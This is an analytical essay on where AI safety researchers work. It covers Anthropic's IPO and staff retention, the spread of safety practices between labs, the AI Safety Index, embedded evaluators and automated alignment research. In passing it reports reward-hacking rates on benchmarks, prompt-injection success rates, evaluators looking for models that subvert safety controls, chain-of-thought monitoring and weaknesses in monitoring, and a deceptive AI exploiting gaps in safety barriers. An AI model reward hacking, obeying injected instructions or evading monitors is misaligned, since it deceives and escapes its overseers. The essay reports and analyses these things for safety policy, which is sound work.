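There is no public data on how many of Anthropic's employees joined because of safety. Full-time safety researchers can only be a small minority of them. Even if Anthropic had hired everyone in McAleese's count of the whole field, they would make up 12% of its present staff. Whether Anthropic still has a safety-minded workforce therefore depends mostly on its engineers, salespeople and managers.

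Amodei told investors before the listing that Anthropic had been "very disciplined" about turning down talented people who didn't fit its culture, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. He has reportedly been less confident in private. Landymore, citing Axios, writes that a source described his doubts about newer employees, which were about money. Anthropic had not publicly commented, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*. The Axios report relies on one anonymous source, but Amodei had more reason to sound confident with investors than in private.

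Dilution may matter less among senior staff. Marks said that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true of Anthropic, the people who make its biggest decisions worry more about AI than its average employee does, though they also tend to own more of the company.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to staff a new superintelligence lab by making offers to researchers at other companies. Some Anthropic employees reportedly received offers worth tens of millions of dollars, and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* mentions packages elsewhere worth hundreds of millions.

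Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He said it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg had thrown a dart at a board and hit their name. He also said that some employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", and that Meta was trying to buy something that can't be bought, alignment with the mission.

Meta hired at least two people from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, according to Mint. Both were engineers who had spent several years at Meta, so they may have been easier to persuade than most. Neither case is strong evidence about safety researchers, and two departures are few for such an expensive hiring campaign.

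But the people who stayed weren't necessarily giving up money. Investors valued Anthropic at $170 billion that summer and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Before dilution from newly issued shares, a stake worth $5 million at the time of Meta's offers would have been worth about $44 million at the listing. People could have turned Zuckerberg down because they believed in the mission or because they expected the shares to soar.

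Anthropic said in its prospectus that competition for qualified employees was exceptionally intense and had escalated significantly, according to Free Press Journal. Companies list every plausible risk in prospectuses, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was losing people. The article also reports base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for Anthropic's staff software engineers, which suggests that the company doesn't rely on its mission alone to compete for employees.

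The attraction of a successful product may not last either. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that the competition for staff was probably cyclical, with people wanting to work for whichever company had the most exciting model. Safety researchers might care less about this than product engineers do, but a lab that falls behind would have less to offer anyone who wants to study the most capable models.

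### Vesting, lock-up and the November listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each when it listed in November 2026. Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees each held equity worth more than $1 million. Around 600 held more than $100 million. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* stresses that these are paper values, not cash. Weinberg reports that someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would, on average, have about $66 million of stock once it vested.

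Vesting means that employees earn their equity in stages by staying at the company. Someone with a $20 million award that vests evenly over four years would lose $10 million by leaving after two years, $2.5 million by leaving after three and a half, and nothing by leaving after four, unless they had received new awards. Anthropic can keep making such awards, but shares bought or granted at today's price are unlikely to grow sixty-sixfold in value.

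A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set period after a listing, so that insiders don't sell too many shares at once. Anthropic let eligible employees sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and will let them sell another 35% after it publishes its results for 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further stages during 2027. The restrictions cover former employees as well as current ones, so the lock-up, unlike vesting, doesn't give employees a reason to stay.

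That reason was still strong before the listing. As of 30 June, about half the value of the company's outstanding options had not vested. Andrew Benson of Hill.com said Anthropic had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. If he is right, Anthropic's high retention partly reflects its share price and is weaker evidence that staff trust the company than it seems.

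Some people already had enough money to leave. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic offered in 2025 to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone with at least two years at the company, up to $2 million each. It completed a much larger buyback, of about $4.7 billion, in April 2026. But the listing has put far more money within reach, and someone with a secure $30 million may not care much about earning another $5 million by staying a year. They could retire, start an organisation or take a badly paid safety job.

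They could also pay for other people's work. If the 600 richest employees each gave away 1% of $100 million, they would raise $600 million, or 80 times OpenAI's $7.5 million grant for outside alignment research. Anthropic encourages donations by matching shares that employees pledge. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety rather than to other causes, such as global health or universities.

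Outside groups funded this way might be less independent than they look. Donors who still hold Anthropic shares would lose money if a nonprofit they supported damaged the company, and a nonprofit that wants another grant might avoid criticising Anthropic. But an employee who has sold most of their shares may be freer to fund Anthropic's critics than a foundation that needs the company's cooperation.

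### Jobs outside the frontier labs

Government institutes, nonprofits and start-ups can offer researchers a workplace that doesn't depend on selling a frontier model, which Anthropic can't. Sharma couldn't publish his account of the pressures inside the company, and Benton wanted to speak to the public about the risks. Both could speak openly more easily elsewhere, although civil servants at the UK AI Security Institute must also keep some information secret.

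These employers are large enough to take many people. In McAleese's count, the institute alone had more technical safety staff than Anthropic. Their main disadvantages are lower pay and less access to the newest models. The listing makes lower pay less of a drawback for Anthropic's early employees, but it doesn't change the difference in access. People whose research depends on unreleased models should therefore be less likely to leave than those who study theory, policy or published models.

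Former lab researchers such as Paul Christiano have also founded their own organisations. Irving is now co-founder and chief scientist of one called Resolution. Founders can choose their own research and governance, but if they need investors, they may soon face the same commercial pressure they wanted to escape. Others, such as John Schulman, who moved from Anthropic to Mira Murati's company, may have left for reasons unrelated to safety.

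Researchers also move to safety-first labs. Carlsmith left a foundation to work on Claude's character, and Fabien Roger moved to Anthropic from Redwood Research.

### Has the clustering slowed?

Public resignations are a poor measure of how many safety researchers are leaving. By Zeki's figures, about 7% of Anthropic's research and engineering staff left in 2025. At that rate, a safety team of 40 would lose about three people a year, and a team of 100 would lose seven. The two prominent departures from safety teams in 2026, Sharma's and Benton's, are consistent with that rate, even if a few others left quietly. Meanwhile, Anthropic says that more than a third of its past fellows joined the company to work on safety.

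The departures have become more visible. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that Anthropic had previously avoided most criticism of this kind. Benton announced his resignation about a week after Coxon did, but said he had left two weeks earlier. He had probably left before Coxon posted anything, so the publicity probably affected when he explained his decision more than the decision itself.

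The clustering probably hadn't slowed by the end of 2026, but the available evidence could easily miss a fall in the number of people applying. Resignation counts don't include a researcher who reads about the pause pledge and takes a job at METR instead of applying.

Money could have a larger effect in 2027, when employees will have more vested equity and be able to sell many more of their shares. If early safety researchers then leave in large numbers for nonprofits and government, unvested equity was probably keeping many of them at Anthropic. If they stay when they would give up little equity by leaving, that will be better evidence that they trust the company than anything they said while waiting for their shares.

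## Whether safety work at one lab reaches the others

Clustering matters less if safety work done at one lab also makes the others' models safer. Economists call such benefits spillovers, because they go to organisations that didn't pay for the work. For example, an OpenAI engineer can read Anthropic's papers for free. If spillovers are small, labs with few safety researchers will miss most of what the other labs know.

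### What is easy to copy

Published methods are the easiest thing to copy, since anyone with enough compute can follow them and open-source tools remove much of the work. Evaluation designs also spread easily, because a lab can run someone else's test on its own model.

Skill is harder to copy, because an experienced researcher can often tell a real result from a fault in the test without being able to write down how. Monitoring of a lab's own AI agents is also hard to copy, since it depends on that lab's code and records. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how METR and Redwood Research each sent someone into OpenAI in the summer of 2026. With access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, they found several weaknesses in its monitoring that reading papers about monitoring would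 not have revealed.

The authority to delay a release is the hardest part of safety work for one lab to copy from another. A company can adopt a rival's rule that dangerous models need stronger safeguards and still leave the release decision to an executive who wants to launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The index's reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

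### Safety frameworks after 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, followed in 2025. The frameworks share a basic design, in which the company lists dangerous abilities, tests its models for them and promises stronger safeguards for models that have them.

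The order suggests that the others copied Anthropic, but *Two Anthropics*, a blog essay updated in August 2026, points out that pressure from regulators could also explain the similarity. The dates fit that explanation too. The British government asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. DeepMind's framework came out days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks. The other labs probably used Anthropic's policy as a template, in large part because governments were pressing them for one.

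Weaker standards can spread as well. The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. OpenAI added a condition about competitors to its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge. Axios interpreted the Index as a sign that voluntary safeguards were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

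### Constitutional AI and chain-of-thought monitoring

In December 2022 Anthropic published a training method called constitutional AI. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgments replace many of the human comparisons that RLHF needs.

Two years later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, wrote in the technical report for its V3 model that it had used constitutional AI, with V3's own votes as the feedback. This is good evidence that it did, because DeepSeek had no obvious reason to credit an American competitor otherwise. But a method can spread without the concern for safety that motivated it. DeepSeek presented constitutional AI as a way to get better answers to open-ended questions, and the Index gave the company an F.

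Other ideas spread because people move. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, to catch it planning something harmful. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had started a cross-industry paper on the technique before joining the company. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before going to OpenAI to work on the technique.

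Balesni was also trying to get several companies to promise jointly to keep their models' reasoning readable. The letter says this could succeed only through extensive contact with people outside OpenAI. The three were defending their own conduct, but they are surely right that nobody can negotiate a joint promise without talking to the other companies. If staff fear being dismissed for such conversations, this kind of work will spread more slowly.

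### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, the companies wanted to find blind spots in their own tests and show that leading labs could work together. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the industry needed to set a standard for collaboration despite its competition for talent and users.

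In one test, two Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions when they were unsure. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but made up more false answers. Each company could therefore see a different way of handling uncertainty and its drawbacks.

The exercise shows that two rivals can share evaluations. It is much weaker evidence that sharing them made any model safer, because neither company has shown publicly that it trained a later model differently as a result. The exercise also covered only models' behaviour in tests, so neither company learned how the other monitors its own agents or decides whether to release a model.

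### How the AI Safety Index works

If safety practices spread freely between companies, we would expect the companies to have similar standards. The best-known comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

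The table sets the results beside McAleese's 2025 estimates of full-time technical safety staff.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | 40 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | 30 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | 5 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | no estimate |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | no estimate |
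| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | no estimate |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | no estimate |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | no estimate |

Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. If one of the seven had graded DeepMind two full letters higher in every area, DeepMind's score would have risen by 2/7, or 0.29, enough to overtake OpenAI. The gap between the top three companies and DeepSeek is too large for one reviewer's grades to explain.

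Companies also get higher grades for disclosing more. Four of the nine didn't answer the institute's survey, and taking part is one of the indicators. A secretive company with good internal controls would do badly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. The institute campaigns for stronger control of AI, and low grades support its case, though that motive wouldn't explain why it ranks one company above another.

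### Safety staff at xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure for using the results of its danger tests to decide whether to release a model. A company in this position could adopt every published evaluation and still have nobody to act on a worrying result.

McAleese counted only five full-time safety researchers at Meta. Even so, it rose from sixth place to fourth in the Index between December 2025 and July 2026, helped by a safety framework that described possible threats in more detail. Its rise shows that a company can improve its grade by writing better policies. The reviewers also said Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which would make it harder for staff to report that a policy wasn't working.

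Much less is known about the Chinese companies. Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. Z.ai builds some safety research into its products, but the reviewers thought its grade mostly reflected Chinese regulation. None of Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek seems to publish a headcount. McAleese did not count them, so "no estimate" in the table does not mean they have no safety staff.

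### Do the grades follow the researchers?

Among the four companies with estimates, the correlation between safety staff and Index score is about 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But with only four companies, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 19% of the time. OpenAI scored higher than DeepMind with half as many safety researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same grade in existential safety, the area that includes technical safety research.

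Even a much stronger correlation would not show that hiring safety researchers improves a company's practices. Leaders who worry about AI may both hire more researchers and write stricter policies. Good grades may also attract researchers. The two measures overlap, because technical safety research is one of the 37 indicators. Both also depend on public information, so a company that reveals little could look worse than it is on both.

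Tests of models' behaviour give a different ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan, a safety start-up, launched in December 2026. One measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and two Anthropic models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

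Google had the best results on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Flash is a smaller and cheaper model than Argon, so the two results come from different systems, but they suggest that what a company chooses to work on matters as well as how many safety researchers it has. The large gap on reward hacking also suggests that the other companies either haven't fully learned whatever OpenAI and Anthropic know about preventing it or have chosen not to use it.

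Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so readers may want another group to confirm that an OpenAI model came first.

### Zarkesh on leading by example

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He left in late summer 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argued that Anthropic's distrust of its rivals had become an obstacle to safety.

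Anthropic justifies building frontier models partly by saying it would be worse if less careful companies led the race. Zarkesh thought this gave people there a reason to think badly of OpenAI and Altman, because if they decided OpenAI was fairly responsible, it would be harder to defend their own contribution to the race. He thought this affected individuals too, including himself, because people who see themselves as altruistic find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful.

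He concluded that this attitude limits Anthropic's influence. Once a company has alienated its rivals, "it is difficult to lead them by example", he wrote, quoted in EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). In another sign of isolation, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that had declined to sign an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. But refusing to sign a rival coalition's letter could reflect a disagreement about policy as easily as distrust.

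Zarkesh's argument seems too strong for methods and public promises. DeepSeek used constitutional AI without needing to trust Anthropic. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators the same day Amodei announced it, despite years of hostility between them. Companies can copy a rival they dislike if customers, governments or recruits expect them to.

The argument is stronger for slowing down, because each company has to rely on what the others do in private. If Anthropic delays training a model and OpenAI secretly carries on, Anthropic falls behind and nobody is safer. Zarkesh said that even with outside evaluators there would be ambiguities, and each lab would need to believe that the others were trying to keep to the spirit of the agreement.

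Zarkesh gave the example of OpenAI's decision in November to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time would have a perplexity of 8. Labs normally guard these figures closely because the figures reveal how fast their models are improving. Zarkesh called the release an olive branch, but he acknowledged that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI might prefer a limit based on it for competitive reasons.

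Amodei published a second essay on pacing the frontier at the end of November. Mowshowitz says in *AI #197* that the essay proposed five elements for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken alone. Zarkesh complained that the essay mentioned OpenAI's disclosure dismissively. Anthropic does not seem to have answered his letter directly.

Zarkesh gave Anthropic much credit for those steps, which included delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. Those transfers would also increase clustering, since Anthropic's share of the field's safety researchers can grow without anyone changing employer.

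### Hiring from outside bodies

Universities, nonprofits and government institutes can also carry safety knowledge between labs, as long as they keep enough experienced people, but the labs recruit from all of them. Of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, for example, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research. Carlsmith and Roger made similar moves to Anthropic.

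Each move takes knowledge into a lab and leaves an outside organisation with one fewer person who can check the labs' claims. The loss is proportionally greater for a small organisation. If four senior researchers leave a team of 20 for a company of 5,000, the team loses a fifth of its people while the company grows by less than 0.1%.

People also move the other way. David Krueger, who helped set up the institute's research as one of its founding directors, is now a professor in Montreal, and several former lab researchers have started nonprofits. No public data shows whether the outside bodies lose more experienced people than they gain. McAleese estimates that the number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, which suggests that the outside bodies can usually find replacements, but a new graduate can't immediately replace somebody who has led a team.

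Employers may also affect what researchers study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help identify the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about 12% of the total, and sort them into eight topics.

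They found that companies' research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on problems that appear after release, such as bias, had declined. They also found little research on risks in fields such as medicine and finance. Their definition of alignment includes ordinary fine-tuning and RLHF, so some of this research also improved the companies' products.

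Companies have the records of how people use their models, which outsiders would need to study many of these neglected problems. University researchers who move to a lab may get access to those records but have less freedom to publish what they find. The study can't show how much unpublished work companies do on these topics.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They then had to agree on terms with the evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

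METR staff have started to get access similar to an Anthropic employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its team will look for signs that models try to subvert their own safety controls or those of their successors.

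| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | From October 2026 | Four months, announced in November 2026 |
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
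| Publication | A broad summary, without being able to say what OpenAI had removed | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | Two reports; OpenAI can remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

The terms improved between the summer and the autumn, because METR and Apollo can now tell readers when something is missing. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

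Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He thought they might satisfy the weaker White House Accord that both companies had signed. Goodfire's work seemed to him more like a contract to help OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for its findings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* confirms that they are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some results.

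The evaluators also have limited capacity. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. If METR still had the 31 people McAleese counted, its team at Anthropic would be about a fifth of its staff. METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI.

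Demand for evaluators is likely to grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies choose their own evaluators, so one known for harsh reports might lose work to a gentler one.

Embedded evaluators could nonetheless help safety work spread. METR can learn at one company which tests catch real problems, then use better tests at the other. Such practical skill is hard to learn from papers. But companies worry that the same people will carry secrets to competitors, and OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. The evaluators will have to share general lessons without revealing where they learned them.

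### If machines do the research

AI agents can now do some alignment research themselves, which could make it matter less where human researchers work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship, gave agents ten known problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each problem without making the model much worse at other tasks.

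The agents' best methods greatly reduced the problems. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to design a method for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

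The comparison is biased towards the agents because each researcher had one attempt at a method, while the study used the best of the methods the agents had produced. If the quality of 100 methods is normally distributed, the best will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so an agent could win even if its typical idea was no better than a person's. But labs care about the best method they can find, and the tests on new benchmarks and larger models make it less likely that the winning methods were lucky.

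If AI agents do much of the safety work, the compute a lab gives to safety could matter more than how many safety researchers it employs. Suppose one lab has 40 safety researchers and another has 15, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. If each adds agents that do the work of 200 people, the totals are 240 and 215, and the ratio falls to 1.1 to 1. If the second lab gives its agents only a quarter as much compute, and they do the work of 50 people, its total is 65 and the ratio rises to 3.7 to 1. Outside groups would gain less from agents unless they also got compute and access to the newest models.

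This depends on the agents doing good work on problems that are hard to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment research tasks have no clear standard of success, and that people often struggle to judge the results. Even without trying to deceive anyone, agents could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a lab confident that a dangerous model is safe.

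The August study mostly avoided this difficulty because it focused on failures that benchmarks already measure. For harder problems, experienced researchers may become more valuable as automation spreads, because somebody has to decide which results to believe. A company with plenty of compute but no real safety team could run the same agents as Anthropic, but it would have few people who could tell when the agents were wrong.

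## One strong safety team or several

Not all safety work reaches rival labs, so a lab with few safety researchers could stay dangerous however good the work is elsewhere. Mark Xu had this worry, and in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* he suggested that more of them should go to Google DeepMind. He suspected that many people join Anthropic without considering DeepMind. Xu spends most of his time on the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, so he wasn't recruiting for either company, though he thanked DeepMind's Neel Nanda for inspiring the post.

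### Xu's argument

Xu's first point was that DeepMind could plausibly build the most capable models, because it has a lot of talent and owns a lot of computers. Anthropic was renting its computers from suppliers such as Amazon. If a supplier started a competing AI project and stopped renting out most of its computers, Anthropic could fall behind, and its large safety team would be working on models that mattered less.

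This premise looks weaker than it did when he wrote. Anthropic has since become valuable enough to find other suppliers or build its own data centres, and DeepMind has been losing researchers to it. But Google still owns its own computers, and nobody can safely rule DeepMind out.

His next premise was that people choose Anthropic because its stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for the average safety researcher to work. If people choose partly for comfort, they may not end up where they would reduce risk the most. Someone might prefer being the 51st safety researcher at a friendly lab to being the 11th at a frustrating one, even if the second lab needs them far more. This can happen even if people are right about Anthropic's culture, and a better culture would make the bias stronger.

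Xu admitted that safety work at DeepMind involves more politics and bureaucracy, and so might be less productive. He thought this mattered most to people who expect to do good mainly through their research. He found it possible, but not that plausible, that most of the impact comes from research. If he's right, much of a safety researcher's value comes from changing the company around them.

*Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, a post by Xu, compares alignment with AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it turns out to be misaligned. Xu said that researchers should keep moving between the two until one more person would reduce the risk of catastrophe by the same amount in either. Applied to labs, this rule makes the quality of the existing team a poor guide to where the next recruit should go. Even if Anthropic had the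 best safety team in the world, one more researcher might reduce the risk more at another lab.

### What the replies disputed

One commenter thought that putting many strong researchers together might bring compounding returns, because they learn from each other and give each other feedback. Research on star scientists only partly supports this.

The same commenter guessed that Anthropic gives each safety researcher more compute than DeepMind does. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis of the companies' research output, offers a little support, but only through hearsay. Its author knows a few safety researchers at DeepMind who seem to find it harder to get resources there. The companies' confidence intervals in the analysis overlapped or nearly did.

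The commenter also expected Anthropic to be easier to influence, because DeepMind was much larger and more bureaucratic. Anthropic has since lost some of that advantage as it has grown.

Another participant, Ray, had spent tens of hours learning about both companies' cultures and trying to influence them. Ray worried that a lab's decision-making process can be "fake", with a formal procedure on paper but ordinary incentives determining what happens. DeepMind seemed to Ray too big and too far gone to fix. Ray thought Anthropic still fell short but might become "the one actually good scaling lab", and that having at least one would be good for the world.

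Ray said that to show it had met this standard, Anthropic would have to use its social capital to explain why the danger of extinction is hard to deal with, and plan to advocate a global shutdown of 20 years or more in at least some circumstances. Dario Amodei's rejection of a pause in November 2026 suggests that Anthropic still fails this test. Ray also found it hard to say why having at least one good lab would help. This is a gap in the argument, since a careful lab doesn't stop a careless one from building something dangerous.

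Other people defended DeepMind. One pointed out that published alignment research is useful wherever people do it, and that a few more safety researchers at DeepMind would neither solve nor worsen the race between companies. Another thought that people overestimate Anthropic's lead on safety. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had supported a "CERN for AI", an international project modelled on the European physics laboratory, while Anthropic had said very little about international coordination. But Google ultimately controls DeepMind. The same commenter had the impression that Google had been neutral or opposed to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, whereas Anthropic eventually said the bill's benefits outweighed its costs.

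Amodei has since called for global cooperation, so the difference on coordination has narrowed.

### O-rings and Swiss cheese

A commenter called kave thought Xu's conclusion depended on whether the O-ring model or the Swiss cheese model better describes a lab's safety work.

O-rings were the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used them as an example of work in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the whole product. He gives each worker a skill *q*, the share of the product's value that survives their part of the job. Leaving out capital, output is proportional to

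*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Ten workers who each preserve 99% of the value together keep about 90% of it. Replacing one of them with someone who preserves only 50% lowers that figure to 46%. Kremer assumes that more workers can't make up for lower quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef.

In this model, good workers are worth most to firms that already have good workers. Suppose two firms have two tasks each, and the four workers have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the two best work together, the firms produce 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 1.06 in total. If each firm gets one worker of each skill level, each produces 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 0.90 in total. The firm with the better staff will therefore outbid the other for the next good worker, and Kremer shows that people of similar skill end up together.

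If safety works like this, an excellent researcher achieves little at a lab with poor security or with leaders who ignore test results, and should go where everything else is already in order. kave added that anyone who believes this might be less excited about working at any frontier lab.

But Kremer's firms sell separate products, so a terrible restaurant doesn't spoil the food at a good one. An AI catastrophe at one lab could harm everyone. Suppose the four skills are the chances that each task goes safely. If only one lab turns out to matter, and each is equally likely to be the one, the chance of safety is 53% with the best people together and 45% with them split up. If both labs have to be safe, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 20%, no matter who works where. Kremer's argument supports one strong team only if the world's safety depends on one lab.

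The Swiss-cheese model comes from James Reason, who used it to explain failures such as medical accidents. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a series of barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and harm follows only when the holes line up.

If each barrier misses 20% of hazards, independently of the others, the first stops 80 out of 100 and the fourth stops less than one more. In that case, the next researcher should go to the lab with the fewest barriers, which is roughly Xu's view.

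In Reason's model, the holes in the barriers line up by chance, but a deceptive AI system might look for them. A single team may also leave the same hole in every barrier it builds, because its members share a blind spot. That is an argument for having several teams that don't all think alike, even if one is better than the rest.

Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* describes an economy that has O-ring jobs alongside "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Safety work probably includes both kinds. Judging whether ambiguous test results justify a release looks like an O-ring job. Trying thousands of prompts to see which get past a safeguard looks closer to a foolproof one. The field could lose little by spreading out the people who do the second kind of work while still gathering those who do the first.

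In the replies to Xu's post on control, one critic argued that work which doesn't address a bottleneck is "approximately useless", so it is better for a thousand people to attack the main problem than to make easy progress elsewhere. Xu replied that nobody can reliably say in advance where the bottlenecks are, and that trying many things helps to find them. His answer is also a reason to have several teams, provided they try different things.

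### An illustration with 60 researchers

A small model can show which of these disagreements matter most. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Sixty safety researchers work at lab A or lab B. One of the labs will build the system that decides how AI turns out, and each is equally likely to be the one. If the decisive lab has *n* safety researchers, the chance of catastrophe is

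0.2 × 20 / (20 + *n*)

With nobody working on safety, the risk is 20%. The first 20 researchers cut it to 10%, and the next 20 cut it to 6.7%, because each person helps less than the one before.

| Assumptions | 30 at A, 30 at B | 50 at A, 10 at B | 60 at A, none at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs equally likely to be decisive | 8.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| A is 80% likely to be decisive | 8.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
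| Half of each lab's work reaches the other | 6.2% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| A team achieves nothing below 40 people, then cuts risk to 2% | 20% | 11% | 11% |

The last two rows go back to labs that are equally likely to be decisive.

An even split does best in the first row because of diminishing returns. With 50 people at A and 10 at B, A's risk is 5.7% and B's is 13.3%. Moving one person from A to B raises A's risk slightly and lowers B's by much more.

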